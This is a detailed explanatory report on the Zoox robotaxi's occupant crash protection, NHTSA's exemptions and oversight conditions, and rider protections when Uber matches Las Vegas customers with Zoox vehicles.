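In March 2022, NHTSA adapted its crash-protection standards to vehicles without steering wheels. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) limited the changes to vehicles whose front seats face forward. The agency wrote that "additional research is necessary" on the risks of rear-facing seats and of "campfire seating," where passengers face each other.

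That September NHTSA ordered Zoox to explain how it had certified the robotaxi. In its *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, NHTSA asked how Zoox had decided which end of a vehicle that drives both ways was the front, and how the choice had affected certification. The choice matters because many federal standards set different requirements for the front and the rear.

Zoox apparently shared some of these doubts. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that federal standards "were deemed inadequate" for two rows of inward-facing seats, and that the company set its own extra targets.

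Other critics have focused on different features. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected to the missing steering wheel and other controls, according to PBS's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*. The transport unions' federation, TTD (2026), listed both occupant-protection standards when it opposed the exemption, but its main worry about passengers was how they would get out after a crash. These concerns may be reasonable, but they aren't evidence that the seats are unsafe.

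Motion sickness is mostly a matter of comfort. The Verge Today reports that Austin Russell, then chief executive of the sensor maker Luminar, called two-way vehicles "a motion sickness problem." Mark Rosekind of Zoox replied that the company's tests suggested most passengers would be fine, partly because of the active suspension, though he acknowledged that 12% to 14% of people get sick while traveling. A rider who dislikes going backward can't always avoid it by choosing a seat. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) warns that the direction of travel may change during a trip.

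### What happens to each row in a crash

In a robotaxi with inward-facing seats, front-row passengers face backward and back-row passengers face forward. If the robotaxi runs into something, it slows abruptly while everyone inside keeps moving toward the front. Front-row passengers press into their seatbacks, while back-row passengers move away from theirs and need their belts and airbags to stop them.

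If another vehicle hits the robotaxi from behind, the cabin jerks forward. The back-row passengers press into their seatbacks, and the front-row passengers move into their belts. The passengers nearest the impact have their backs to it, whichever end is hit.

A seatback can spread the force over the whole back and support the head, while a belt concentrates it on the chest and hips and leaves the head, arms and legs free to swing. This is why babies ride in rear-facing child seats. But an adult gets the same benefit only if the seatback is strong enough, tall enough and evenly firm.

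If a crash changes a vehicle's speed by 50 km/h (31 mph), or 13.9 meters per second, in 0.1 seconds, the average acceleration is 139 meters per second squared. That is about 14 g, or 20 times the deceleration of a very hard stop at 0.7 g. To slow down with the cabin, a 75 kg passenger would need an average force of about 10,400 newtons, slightly more than the weight of a metric ton, and the peak force would be higher.

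Most city crashes change a vehicle's speed by less than this, and the robotaxi's weight helps reduce the change. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) lists a maximum loaded weight of 3,000 kg. The table uses that weight for illustrative crashes and assumes that the colliding vehicles move together after the impact.

| Crash | Change in the robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|
| A 2,000 kg car hits the stopped robotaxi from behind at 50 km/h | 20 km/h |
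| The robotaxi and a 2,000 kg car collide head-on, each at 40 km/h | 32 km/h |
| The robotaxi hits a rigid wall at 40 km/h | 40 km/h |
| The robotaxi and a 12,000 kg truck collide head-on, each at 40 km/h | 64 km/h |

Rear-end collisions with a stopped vehicle were the most common crashes in the California reports on automated vehicles. In these crashes, backward-facing passengers depend on their belts, but the change in speed is usually modest. Severe frontal crashes are rarer, and protection in them depends more on the front row's seatbacks.

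The front row is also close to the point of impact. The robotaxi has very little bodywork beyond its wheels, which helps it turn tightly but concentrates the energy of a crash in a small area. The structure of the electric drive unit absorbs part of that energy, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Zoox has also fitted airbags behind the head restraints to protect passengers from debris entering the cabin.

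Passengers could also hit each other. In a frontal crash, the arms and legs of people in the back row swing toward the people opposite, even if everyone is belted. Airbags that drop from the ceiling should keep their heads apart. Zoox's manual lists no airbag for the knees or shins, so legs might still collide. In an ordinary car, the same passengers might hit their knees on the seat in front, and no public test shows which is worse.

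Facing forward or backward makes little difference in a side crash. The main dangers are hitting the door or window on the side of the impact and, for people on the far side, hitting the passenger in the next seat. Those dangers exist in any car with two seats side by side.

### Loose bags and unbelted riders

At 14 g, holding a 10 kg bag in place would take about 1,400 newtons, equal to the weight of about 140 kg, which nobody could hold with their arms. The bag would continue at almost its original speed while the cabin slowed around it. After sliding half a meter it would be moving at about 42 km/h relative to the cabin, and after 70 cm at the full 50 km/h. At that speed, it would hit a passenger as hard as if it had fallen almost 10 meters.

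Luggage can fly forward in any car, but in most cars seatbacks separate the people in front from the back seat. In the robotaxi, a bag from the back row would fly toward the faces and chests of the people opposite.

Zoox asks riders to put small items on an empty seat beside them and larger ones, such as suitcases, on the floor in front of them. It warns that a laptop or other hard object on a rider's lap could cause injury in a crash. Putting heavy items on the floor is sensible, because a sliding suitcase would probably hit someone's legs rather than their head. Putting a small bag on a back-row seat is less sensible, and Zoox mentions no net or strap to hold it. Riders who use walkers or folding wheelchairs must also keep them on the floor.

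An unbelted passenger poses the same problem on a larger scale. In a frontal crash, an unbelted passenger in the back row could cross the cabin and strike a properly belted one. An unbelted passenger in the front row would at first press into the seatback, but could then slide up it or bounce toward the other row.

Zoox reduces this risk by refusing to start a ride until everyone has buckled up. If a passenger unbuckles during the ride, staff receive an alert, remind the passenger to buckle up, and may end the ride if the passenger doesn't comply. This is stricter than the warning chime in most private cars. A passenger can still be unprotected for some time, since the robotaxi stops only where it is safe.

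### What tests with donated bodies found

Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, rode rocket sleds in the mid-20th century to learn how much deceleration people can survive. Researchers at Ohio State University later reported in a presentation that his backward-facing seat caused no injuries at up to 40 g. The seat had a continuous, firm back that supported the whole torso and head, with no soft foam. Another officer, Eli Beeding, also went through a 40 g test. He passed out and went into shock, but doctors found only bad bruising on his back. Kang, Pradhan and colleagues (2023), in *PMHS Responses and Injuries in a Homogeneous Rear-Facing Seat Condition*, used this history to explain why they wanted to test a more uniform seat.

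Modern car seats are different, and so are most taxi passengers. The Ohio State researchers worked with NHTSA to find out what happens in a frontal crash to someone riding backward in an ordinary car seat. They strapped donated bodies into seats on a sled, which reproduces a crash's sudden change of speed without destroying a vehicle. They attached sensors to the bones and examined the bodies for injuries afterward.

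Kang's *PMHS Biomechanical Responses and Injury Mechanisms in Rear-Facing Rigid Seat Tests* presents preliminary results for 22 bodies. Fourteen went through a speed change of 56 km/h (35 mph) and eight a change of 24 km/h (15 mph). The average ages of the two groups were 61 and 65, respectively. The team used a second-row seat from a Honda Odyssey minivan and a driver's seat from a Honda Accord, each reclined 25 or 45 degrees from upright. A frame stopped the seatbacks from bending backward.

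The 2023 tests used a specially built rigid seat that was uniform across its width and covered with comfort foam and energy-absorbing foam. The researchers tested three male bodies in it.

| Speed change | Seat | Bodies | Main injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 km/h | Production car seats | 8 | No rib or pelvis fractures, but minor looseness in the neck joints of 4 |
| 56 km/h | Production car seats | 14 | Rib and pelvis fractures, with some torn spleens and collapsed lungs |
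| 56 km/h | Uniform rigid seat | 3 | 30, 0 and 13 rib fractures, and pelvis fractures in all three |

The results at 24 km/h are encouraging, because a speed change of that size is more typical of a collision in city traffic. At 56 km/h the results are worrying, because the researchers rated the worst chest injury in the uniform seat 5 on a scale where 5 is critical and 6 is usually fatal. They had suspected that uneven seatbacks contributed to the fractures in earlier tests, but the uniform seatback did not prevent fractures either.

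The type of belt also seemed to matter. The Odyssey's shoulder belt was built into the seat, while the Accord's ran from a fixed point outside it. In *Effects of Seatback Recline and Belt Restraint Type on PMHS Responses*, Kang, Stammen and colleagues (2022) compared the two at 56 km/h and found that the fixed belt was associated with higher loads on the seatback, more sliding and more injuries. The sliding, known as ramping, happens because a reclined seatback acts partly as a slope. If the body slides far enough up, the head can rise above the head restraint and bend sharply backward, as happened in some of the tests with the seatback at 45 degrees.

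But the two belts came with two different seats, so the belt may not explain the whole difference. Zoox doesn't specify in its rider manual whether its shoulder belts are attached to the seats or to the vehicle's body, and it doesn't describe a way to recline the seats. If the seats are fixed fairly upright, ramping should be less of a problem than in the 45-degree tests.

These results may not apply directly to Zoox. The researchers tested Honda seats and a laboratory seat, with only three or four bodies in each combination of seat and angle at 56 km/h. Most of the bodies were of people in their fifties and sixties, whose bones break more easily than those of younger adults, though the oldest of the three in the uniform seat, a man of 69, had no broken ribs. The researchers also did not run the same crash with bodies facing forward, so the tests do not show that facing backward is worse.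 A forward-facing person of the same age could also break ribs against a belt at that speed.

The tests raise doubts about the usual ways of checking a seat. Kang noted that crash-test dummies had not been validated for rear impacts, and that computer models of the human body had been validated only at speeds below 17 km/h. In the 2023 tests, front-to-back compression of the chest was similar in the bodies with and without broken ribs. Upward stretching of the chest matched the number of fractures better. Three bodies are too few to establish this, but if it is right, a dummy that measures only chest compression could miss a serious injury.

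Boyle, Tatem and Chaka studied conventional rear seats for NHTSA because these may become the main seats in driverless vehicles. They ran 25 sled tests in mock-ups of seven vehicles, with a dummy the size of an average man. Their work is more relevant to the robotaxi's back row, whose passengers depend on belts and airbags in a frontal crash, than to its front row.

### Zoox's belts and airbags

Every seat in the robotaxi has a lap and shoulder belt with two tightening systems. When the vehicle detects that a crash is likely, a motor takes up the slack and can hold the belt tight for up to 20 seconds. It loosens the belt if the crash doesn't happen. In a crash, a small explosive charge may tighten the belt further. Early tightening helps passengers who can't see the road ahead and so have no chance to brace themselves.

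The numbers in Zoox's manual add up to 16 airbags, of five kinds:

- **Horseshoe:** Two U-shaped airbags, one for each direction of travel, drop from the ceiling. They protect passengers in side crashes and rollovers, and give the frontal airbags something to push against.
- **Frontal:** One drops from the ceiling in front of each seat.
- **Rear:** One for each direction of travel drops behind the head restraints and keeps out debris.
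- **Seat side:** One beside each seat protects the pelvis in a side crash.
- **Seat pan:** One inside each seat cushion raises its front edge, so that the passenger doesn't slide under the lap belt.

A control unit selects which airbags to fire based on the direction and severity of the crash and which seats are occupied and buckled. The seat-pan airbags fire only under forward-facing passengers in a fast frontal crash. Passengers facing backward have less need for these airbags because they press into the seatback in such a crash and are less likely to slide under the belt.

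Zoox gives less detail about how it protects the front row when another vehicle hits the robotaxi hard from behind. In that kind of crash, front-row passengers move into their belts much as back-row passengers do in a frontal crash, but the seat-pan airbags do not fire. Zoox describes the frontal airbags as protection "in a frontal crash" and does not mention whether they also fire for the front row in a severe rear-end crash. Axios' earlier article *The robotaxi era will require a rethinking of vehicle safety* (2021) suggests that they might, because it describes airbags that respond to the direction of the impact.

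The head restraints are part of the seats and don't adjust, but Zoox designed them for a range of heights. This prevents a common problem in ordinary cars, where the previous rider has left the restraint too low. But a very tall passenger can't raise the restraint, and its support matters most for passengers facing backward in a frontal crash.

### Children and child seats

Zoox has largely avoided the hardest questions about child seats by not carrying small children. In the August 2025 letter that allowed free rides, NHTSA (2025) barred passengers under 8 and required anyone under 18 to ride with an adult, in line with Zoox's terms of service. Zoox recommends a booster for children 8 or older who are shorter than 4 feet 9 inches. For those under 4 feet 1 inch, it recommends a high-backed booster, which gives extra head support.

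Seating a younger child would need more thought because parents install most child seats to face a particular way, and the robotaxi can change direction mid-trip. A baby's seat that faced backward at the start could face forward by the end, losing the main benefit of its rear-facing design. NHTSA's *Research & Evaluation* lists a study sponsored by the agency that uses computer models to examine how children would fare in unconventional seating.

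Airbags can also injure small passengers. A weight sensor in each seat helps the robotaxi distinguish adults from children and objects, and a light on the touchscreen shows when the frontal airbag is off. Zoox acknowledges that the sensor may leave the airbag on for some children and off for some very small adults. It advises adults who see the light to sit upright in the middle of the seat and change seats if the light stays on.

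### Which of Zoox's claims can outsiders check?

Zoox began testing prototypes in 2018 and finished its physical tests before it certified the robotaxi on 30 June 2022. In its reply to NHTSA's order, Zoox (2022) wrote that it had assessed 20 federal standards with NHTSA's published procedures, four with minor adjustments, and three with its own procedures for applying the vehicle's controls. It hired many of the test laboratories that NHTSA uses. The public copy of the reply leaves out the detailed answers, so outsiders can't see which standards needed adjustments or how close the robotaxi came to any limit.

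Amanda Prescott, Zoox's director of homologation, told ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that the frontal and side tests used dummies the size of an average man and of a small woman, one shorter and lighter than about 95% of women. She said that FMVSS 305, the federal standard on the integrity of electric powertrains, added a test that simulates a fast rear impact, and that Zoox set its own targets for back-row passengers, whom the federal frontal test doesn't assess.

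| Zoox's claim | What the public can check |
|---|---|
| A ride won't start until everyone buckles up | Any rider can try it |
| Five kinds of airbag protect every seat | The manual describes them, but Zoox has published no test of how they perform |
| The robotaxi passed key federal crash tests | Zoox has named the standards and the dummies, but not released the measurements |
| Protection is equal to five stars in all four seats | Zoox has given no figures to support the comparison |
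| Passengers are equally safe facing either way | Zoox has published no comparison of the two rows |

The five-star claim comes from a company statement reported by Auto Rental News. Five stars is the top score in NHTSA's crash ratings for car buyers, and the phrase "equal to" suggests that Zoox made its own comparison. The claim about facing either way appeared in Axios in 2021, a year before Zoox certified the vehicle. It may be true, but a crash affects the two rows so differently that one test result could not establish it.

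NHTSA has examined the robotaxi but has not crash-tested it. Its staff inspected two vehicles and reported "multiple apparent noncompliances" to Zoox in December 2024, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), in an article from The Washington Post, described an inspection with calipers, a ruler and scales. The inspectors mostly objected to missing controls and visibility equipment. This kind of inspection can't measure the load on a passenger's neck in a crash.

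The vehicles have also changed since the original crash tests. Zoox requested its 2025 exemption for 2024 and 2026 models. It may have repeated the tests or found that nothing relevant had changed, but it has not published an explanation.

### What did NHTSA waive?

Two of the eight standards in Zoox's Part 555 exemption concern occupant protection. FMVSS 201 limits how hard a person's head can hit parts of the interior. FMVSS 208 covers seat belts, airbags and protection in frontal crashes. NHTSA did not waive the crash-performance requirements of either standard, which are an important safeguard for passengers.

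NHTSA's brief descriptions don't specify which clauses the exemption covers. In its March 2026 request for comments (Federal Register, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements*), the agency wrote only that Zoox wanted an exemption from "portions of" each standard. In the summary of the July grant, NHTSA (2026) referred only to "certain requirements."

Several other documents point to sun visors and labels. Clause S5.4 of FMVSS 201 requires padded sun visors for the outer front seats, and clause S4.5.1 of FMVSS 208 requires airbag warning labels, including one on the visor. The robotaxi has no driver to shade from the sun. Zoox's supporting documents include an appendix titled "airbag label." In its plans to update the rules for driverless vehicles, NHTSA describes the changes to standards 201 and 208 as "sun visors and warning labels." It adds that exemptions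 may no longer be necessary once it has finished all the updates.

Zoox's account of the dispute fits this explanation. In its 2025 request for a demonstration exemption, Zoox wrote that NHTSA's objections concerned controls for human drivers and aids to their vision, such as wipers and mirrors. It did not mention crash performance. Prescott also said the robotaxi met FMVSS 208.

So NHTSA very probably waived S5.4 and part of S4.5.1, and left the crash tests in force. If it had excused a passenger vehicle from its main frontal crash test, it probably would have said so prominently in its announcement. The waiver from FMVSS 208 might also cover other items meant for a driver, such as the position of an airbag warning light.

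NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison told Reuters that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle," Carrier Management reports. He was explaining why NHTSA could waive the standards, so his statement does not establish how safe inward-facing seats are.

Keeping the crash tests in force is only partly reassuring. In the main tests under FMVSS 208, a vehicle hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 mph (56 km/h) with belted dummies in the outer front seats. Other tests use unbelted dummies at 20 to 25 mph. The dummies measure forces on the head, neck, chest and thighs, and each measurement has to stay below a limit. The top speed of 35 mph is the same as in the more severe tests on donated bodies.

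In an ordinary car, the front seats face forward, so the dummies move into the belts and airbags that the standard mainly covers. In the robotaxi, the front row faces backward. If Zoox placed the dummies there, they would have pressed into the seatbacks, and the Ohio State researchers considered dummies unproven for that situation. If Zoox instead treated the forward-facing row as the front, the dummies suited the test, but the result did not cover the passengers facing backward. Zoox's extra targets for the back row suggest that it tested both rows. NHTSA asked Zoox which end is the front, and without the answer, outsiders can't tell which results Zoox used to certify the vehicle.

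In a 2022 footnote to the new rule, NHTSA explained that it had generally designed the standards for forward-facing seats, and that applying them to campfire seating would take more research, which was already under way. The update to standards 201 and 208 planned in 2026 is much narrower and would focus on "the requirement for sun visors," according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda*.

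## Do federal conditions and Uber's matching rules protect riders?

Federal conditions and Uber's matching rules protect riders only in part. NHTSA's conditions give it far more information about the robotaxi than the public has and let the agency restrict or end the service. But the conditions did not prevent the lane crossings or the drive into smoke, and NHTSA has no driving test that automated vehicles must pass. Uber's customers can probably turn down a Zoox when the app offers them one, but few will know enough about its record to base their decision on it.

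### From self-certification to exemption

Zoox originally said that it needed no exemption. In July 2022 it announced that it had certified the robotaxi as meeting every applicable federal standard. NHTSA later called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for self-certifying such a vehicle instead of seeking an exemption.

NHTSA and Zoox disagreed about how to interpret rules written for human drivers. NHTSA held that a vehicle must have certain hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors even if a computer does all the driving. In its June 2025 exemption request, Zoox replied that the agency had already accepted that such a vehicle needs no driver's seat and can omit some manual controls, which could make the remaining requirements ambiguous. This is a reasonable argument for clearer rules, but a weaker one for putting the vehicle on public roads before settling the question.

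In September 2022, NHTSA ordered Zoox to explain its certification, and Zoox answered that November. In March 2023, the agency opened an audit query into 64 robotaxis. An audit query investigates whether a manufacturer had good grounds for certifying a vehicle. NHTSA sent Zoox the inspection report listing apparent violations 21 months later, and Zoox kept driving on public roads. When Zoox later asked for an exemption, it wrote that it understood it could keep driving there while the agency decided.

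On 4 August 2025 NHTSA granted Zoox a one-year demonstration exemption and closed the audit query without making a final decision on whether the certification had been wrong. But it made Zoox remove or cover every statement that the robotaxi met all federal standards, so in practice Zoox lost the argument. The exemption excluded certain 2023 models, which Zoox had already taken off the road.

NHTSA had previously used the same legal power only for imports, exempting 347 automated vehicles from 2016 through 2024. It described the Zoox decision as its first demonstration exemption for automated vehicles built in the United States.

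### What the 2025 conditions caught and missed

NHTSA's permission letter contained 28 conditions. Zoox could not keep any fares. In Clark County it could use only approved roads with posted limits of 45 mph or less, and in San Francisco the limit was 25 mph. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty whenever the vehicles were running, ready to make any of them stop or pull over.

At first Zoox could operate no more than 50 robotaxis at a time. To lift that cap, it had to report on a full month of driving, provide further data, meet with NHTSA and "reasonably" consider the agency's feedback. This gave NHTSA a chance to raise concerns before the fleet grew, but the letter did not require Zoox to reach any particular level of driving performance.

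The reporting conditions were stricter. Zoox had to notify NHTSA of a crash or injury within one business day. It had five business days for other events that put someone at risk, such as an unexpected lane departure or a vehicle stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes. Each month it also had to report:

- the miles driven by each robotaxi
- every time a robotaxi sped up or slowed down at more than 0.5 g, or at a lower threshold tied to its capabilities
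- every unplanned shutdown of the ADS
- every unplanned request for help
- every loss of contact with the operations center for more than 15 seconds

NHTSA could use these figures to calculate the robotaxi's crash rate and see whether hard braking was becoming more common. In 2024, it had to open an investigation to get comparable braking data. Outsiders can't make these checks, because NHTSA does not appear to have published the monthly reports.

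The lane crossings are a good test of this system. The first known crossing happened on 26 August 2025, about three weeks after NHTSA issued the letter. Zoox had to report unexpected lane departures that put anyone at risk, so the agency probably learned of some robotaxi crossings within days. Zoox kept carrying passengers while it looked for more crossings, and it filed the recall in late December. The letter specified when Zoox had to report a lane departure but set no limit on the number of departures.

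NHTSA had banned the robotaxis from operating in heavy smoke, but that ban works only if the software or a remote employee notices the smoke in time. The same is true of the bans on driving in heavy fog and on flooded roads. In June 2026, a robotaxi drove into heavy smoke because its software could not detect smoke reliably. This may not have been a violation, because NHTSA's letter allowed temporary departures from its limits when a vehicle had to react safely to something unexpected.

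Zoox reported the smoke event on the fourth business day, within the deadline. By then the robotaxi was long out of danger, so the report could protect only passengers and firefighters who might encounter other robotaxis later. Zoox took another 20 days to install new software on the whole fleet. NHTSA could have suspended the exemption in the meantime, but there is no public sign that it did.

### What NHTSA decided in July 2026

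Zoox applied for its Part 555 exemption on 22 August 2025, 18 days after it received permission for the demonstration. The Federal Register notice *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* opened 30 days of public comment on 11 March 2026. NHTSA published the grant on 31 July (91 FR 48494).

The exemption runs until 31 July 2028. It covers parts of eight standards on defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, glass and two aspects of protecting passengers. NHTSA very probably left the crash tests in force. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of its two years, but it may not sell any to the public.

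Zoox relied on one of the four legal grounds for a Part 555 exemption, which applies when complying with the standards would prevent a manufacturer from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the vehicle safety law. An applicant using this ground does not have to show that its vehicle is safer than others or that the waived rules are bad in general.

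NHTSA accepted that the robotaxi met this test. The finding can be read as a judgment about equipment. A brake pedal lets a human slow the car, and a wiper lets a human see through the windshield. NHTSA can assess whether the robotaxi's electronic braking and sensors do those jobs at least as well. It can't compare the driving software with a federal standard because none exists.

Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, praised the vehicle's systems in comments to Reuters but said the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system "will operate appropriately," according to the version published by Claims Journal. A rider who hears that the government found a Zoox at least as safe as an ordinary car could easily think that finding covers how well it drives, but NHTSA left that question to supervision.

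The official abstract of the grant does not mention Zoox's crashes or recalls, although NHTSA approved the exemption three weeks after Zoox filed the smoke recall. The omission fits the agency's position that it could not demand better driving performance when deciding on an exemption. On that reasoning, a history of driving faults could lead to tighter conditions but would not count against the finding of equal safety.

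NHTSA will supervise Zoox mainly through a series of Operational Authorizations, issued under what it calls an "enhanced oversight condition." It may update and expand them as the technology matures, but the abstract does not explain how it will judge maturity. The authorizations are probably the public letters NHTSA described in March, when it wrote that it might set operating terms and change them later. If so, NHTSA can keep Zoox out of certain places or conditions without canceling the whole exemption.

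Zoox must also report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep all its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where its vehicles drive. The maps are useful to riders and city officials. US regulators can more easily oversee remote operators who are in the country, but the requirement doesn't guarantee that they are well trained or that there are enough of them.

| | Demonstration exemption | Part 555 exemption |
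|---|---|---|
| Period | 4 August 2025 to 4 August 2026 | 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 |
| Fares | Zoox could not keep any | Allowed, with state and local approval |
| Vehicles | Listed robotaxis only, at most 50 at a time to begin with | Up to 2,500 in each of two years |
| Where and how they drive | Roads, speeds and weather limited in the letter | Operational Authorizations that NHTSA can change |
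| Events that Zoox must report | Crashes, injuries, lane departures, long stops, hard braking and others | Crashes, inappropriate stops, lane departures and others |
| If problems arise | NHTSA could modify, suspend or revoke | NHTSA can adjust the conditions, suspend operations or withdraw the exemption |

Zoox began charging for rides ten days after it received its Part 555 exemption, presumably in robotaxis it already had. NHTSA plans to give its administrator discretion to apply these exemptions to vehicles built before a grant takes effect, which suggests that they ordinarily cover only later vehicles. The abstract does not explain how Zoox's exemption came to cover its existing robotaxis.

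Morrison's threat to withdraw the exemption gives Zoox a strong reason to cooperate, since it could not legally run its business without one. But withdrawal is drastic, and NHTSA may hesitate to use it against a company whose success it has promoted. The threat may also become less credible as more people rely on the service. Smaller steps, such as stopping service in one area or in poor visibility, are more likely to protect riders because NHTSA can take them quickly and for less serious faults.

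### How an Uber request leads to a Zoox

In Las Vegas, a rider who requests UberX, Comfort, Electric, Comfort Electric or Wait & Save may get a Zoox without asking for a robotaxi, according to Technopolis News. Riders can turn on autonomous rides in the app's preferences to improve their odds of getting a robotaxi, although Kommersant notes that this does not guarantee one. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has said that a dedicated option for autonomous rides will come "as availability and reliability improve."

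The existing preference covers more than one company. Motional also carries Uber customers in Las Vegas, and *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026) reported on 2 December that its vehicles there had become fully driverless. Motional's cars have an ordinary layout that seats three passengers in the back and one in front. Riders can therefore state a preference for automated rides in general, but they cannot choose Motional's forward-facing seats over Zoox's cabin, or one company's safety record over the other's.

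Riders can probably decline a Zoox robotaxi. For Motional, Uber promises to notify riders each time it matches them with a robotaxi and to let them accept it or switch to a ride with a driver. Uber has good reasons to do the same for Zoox, since sending a robotaxi to someone who won't ride in it benefits no one. But Uber describes its preference setting as a way to get more autonomous rides, so leaving it off probably makes a match less likely without ruling one out.

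The protection therefore depends on riders reading a notification and being willing to act on it. Someone outside a casino at midnight with four minutes to wait may tap "accept" without much thought. Declining might also mean a longer wait, and Uber adds no charge for the robotaxi, so price gives riders no reason to consider the choice.

Under the 2025 letter, Zoox could not carry children under 8. An ordinary Uber request doesn't include every passenger's age, so a parent traveling with a five-year-old could be matched with a Zoox that isn't allowed to carry the child. If Zoox has kept the rule, Uber needs to tell riders before the robotaxi arrives. Otherwise some parents will discover it at the curb, and a few may be tempted to ignore it.

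The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706B* (2026) requires a company that connects passengers with driverless vehicles to give them the license plate number before they get in. If it charges a fare, it must explain how it calculates the amount and offer an estimate. It must also give passengers contact details for the state regulator and have a system for handling complaints. These rules don't require it to mention crashes, recalls or which way the seats face.

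Riders in the free Las Vegas service had one protection that Uber's customers may not have. The 2025 letter required Zoox to tell every member of the public, before boarding, that the vehicle was part of a demonstration and exempt from some federal standards. That letter expired more than three months before Uber's launch. NHTSA's general rules for Part 555 vehicles call for a label listing the standards each vehicle is exempt from, but a label about wipers and mirrors would not tell riders how often a robotaxi crosses lane lines.

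### Who helps in an emergency, and who pays?

Zoox's staff are best placed to help if a robotaxi gets into trouble. The company told NHTSA in 2025 that it was responsible for remote guidance, maintenance and customer support. According to the agency's letter that August, passengers could speak with Zoox's remote center at any time, and field staff had to be available to go to any vehicle and move it out of the way.

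Uber tells Motional riders in Las Vegas who need help during a trip to use support in the app or the safety tools behind a blue shield icon. If it gives Zoox riders the same instructions, they will be able to seek help from either company. That could be useful after a ride, when a passenger wants a refund or has left a phone behind, but it could waste time during one. Uber's support staff presumably cannot stop a Zoox, so a passenger who sees the vehicle heading for oncoming traffic would do better to use the link to Zoox inside the cabin.

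Police and firefighters also need to know whom to call. On 20 August 2026, the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved a permit for Aviari Services, the company through which Uber offers robotaxi rides in the state. It required Aviari, like Tesla and Waymo, to give first responders a 24-hour emergency contact. When a Zoox is blocking a fire engine, the contact will help only if whoever answers can reach Zoox's remote staff immediately.

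Liability is less clear. Nevada requires robotaxi companies to carry insurance, and Aviari had to meet that requirement before starting service. A passenger hurt in a crash might have a claim against another driver, against Zoox or against Uber for arranging the ride. Zoox built the vehicle, owns it and wrote the software that drives it, so it cannot easily blame a separate driver, owner or manufacturer. In that respect a Zoox crash is simpler than one in an ordinary Uber, where those may all be different parties.

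Uber and Zoox do not appear to have published how they would divide the cost of an injury. Uber's standard US terms have long required passengers to take most disputes, including injury claims, to private arbitration. Whether such a clause would also cover a claim against Zoox may depend on its exact wording and how a court interprets it. Arbitration also affects the public, because it usually keeps private the internal documents and vehicle data that a lawsuit can reveal. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers do not accept a ride-hailing company's terms merely by being on the same street, so they would generally be free to sue.

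Nevada requires companies to report their number of crashes and the highest, lowest and average resulting payments for injuries and for property damage, mainly so the state can check whether it requires enough insurance. The first report covers six months of operation and is due in the seventh month, and the second covers the first year. The state keeps individual reports confidential and gives the legislature only combined figures, so the reports won't help riders compare Zoox with Waymo or Motional.

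These reports also leave out some of the most informative events. The law counts a vehicle as providing transportation only from the moment a company accepts a request until the passengers get out, so the reports exclude crashes that happen while a robotaxi waits for its next request. The robotaxis in the driveway crash, the scooter collision and the smoke event were all empty. Empty robotaxis on their way to pick someone up do count, but a count that excludes other empty robotaxis could mislead riders.

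### Do Uber riders know what they are agreeing to?

People who use Zoox's own app have made a more deliberate choice than Uber's customers. They installed the app and requested a ride knowing that no human would be driving. Uber's customers may have done none of this, and some will first learn what a Zoox is from a notification and first see its facing seats when the doors open.

The deal is likely to bring in many such people. Technopolis News reports that Uber and Zoox named themselves the rideshare and robotaxi partners for MGM Resorts' Las Vegas properties under a multi-year deal. They will work on pickup points and on signs to help guests find the robotaxis. Hotel guests are often visitors who don't follow local news about driverless cars. Clear signs should make boarding easier and may keep people from walking into traffic to find their ride. But the signs also make the service look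 like an established part of the hotel, which could lead guests to assume that someone has checked its driving more thoroughly than NHTSA has.

The two groups differ less in what they know than in how much choice they have. Zoox gives its customers a rider manual but no crash rate, so even a customer who read everything the company has released would not know whether the ride is safer than one with a human driver.

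Uber could reasonably point out that it doesn't tell riders about a human driver's past crashes either. Riders see a name, a car and a star rating, which most people think is enough. They also have a lifetime of experience with human drivers, so they can tell when one is tired or driving too fast, and they can ask to get out. They have less basis for judging software, which may drive smoothly for weeks and then fail in a situation it has never handled properly. A fault can also affect the whole fleet at once, so switching to a different Zoox would not help.

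A better notice could be short. When Uber matches riders with a Zoox robotaxi, it could tell them that the vehicle has no human controls and that some seats face backward, and link to a page with Zoox's recalls, crashes and mileage. Most people would ignore the link, but journalists and researchers would read it, which would give Zoox a stronger incentive to keep the figures good. The dedicated option that Khosrowshahi promised would also help, provided Uber stopped sending robotaxis to people who had not chosen it. Riders can already choose a particular robotaxi company by using its own app. Waymo opened in Las Vegas in mid-September, according to Loupia's *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur* (2026).

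Even perfect disclosure to passengers would not help most of the people hurt so far. The motorcyclists and scooter riders in Zoox's known injury crashes had not ordered a ride, so Uber's matching rules do not protect them either. Their safety depends on NHTSA, Nevada and Zoox's willingness to stop its vehicles when something looks wrong.

### From 105 robotaxis toward 1,000

According to Engadget's *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service*, Nevada's limit of 1,000 robotaxis applies to Aviari's first 12 months, and Zoox shares it with Motional. The July recall covered 105 robotaxis, which was Zoox's entire fleet across all cities. Zoox would have to expand almost tenfold to reach 1,000, and doing so under Uber's permit would leave no room for Motional.

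Zoox also holds its own Nevada permit. It applied for up to 100 vehicles in the first year, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2025). While the state considered that request, the Authority's *Order and Permit* (2025) allowed Zoox 65 vehicles, for free rides only. The website Live in the Future (2026) lists the later permit at 100 vehicles, which matches the application, though the site makes an arithmetic mistake in totaling all the permits. It is unclear whether a robotaxi that takes requests from both apps counts toward both limits.

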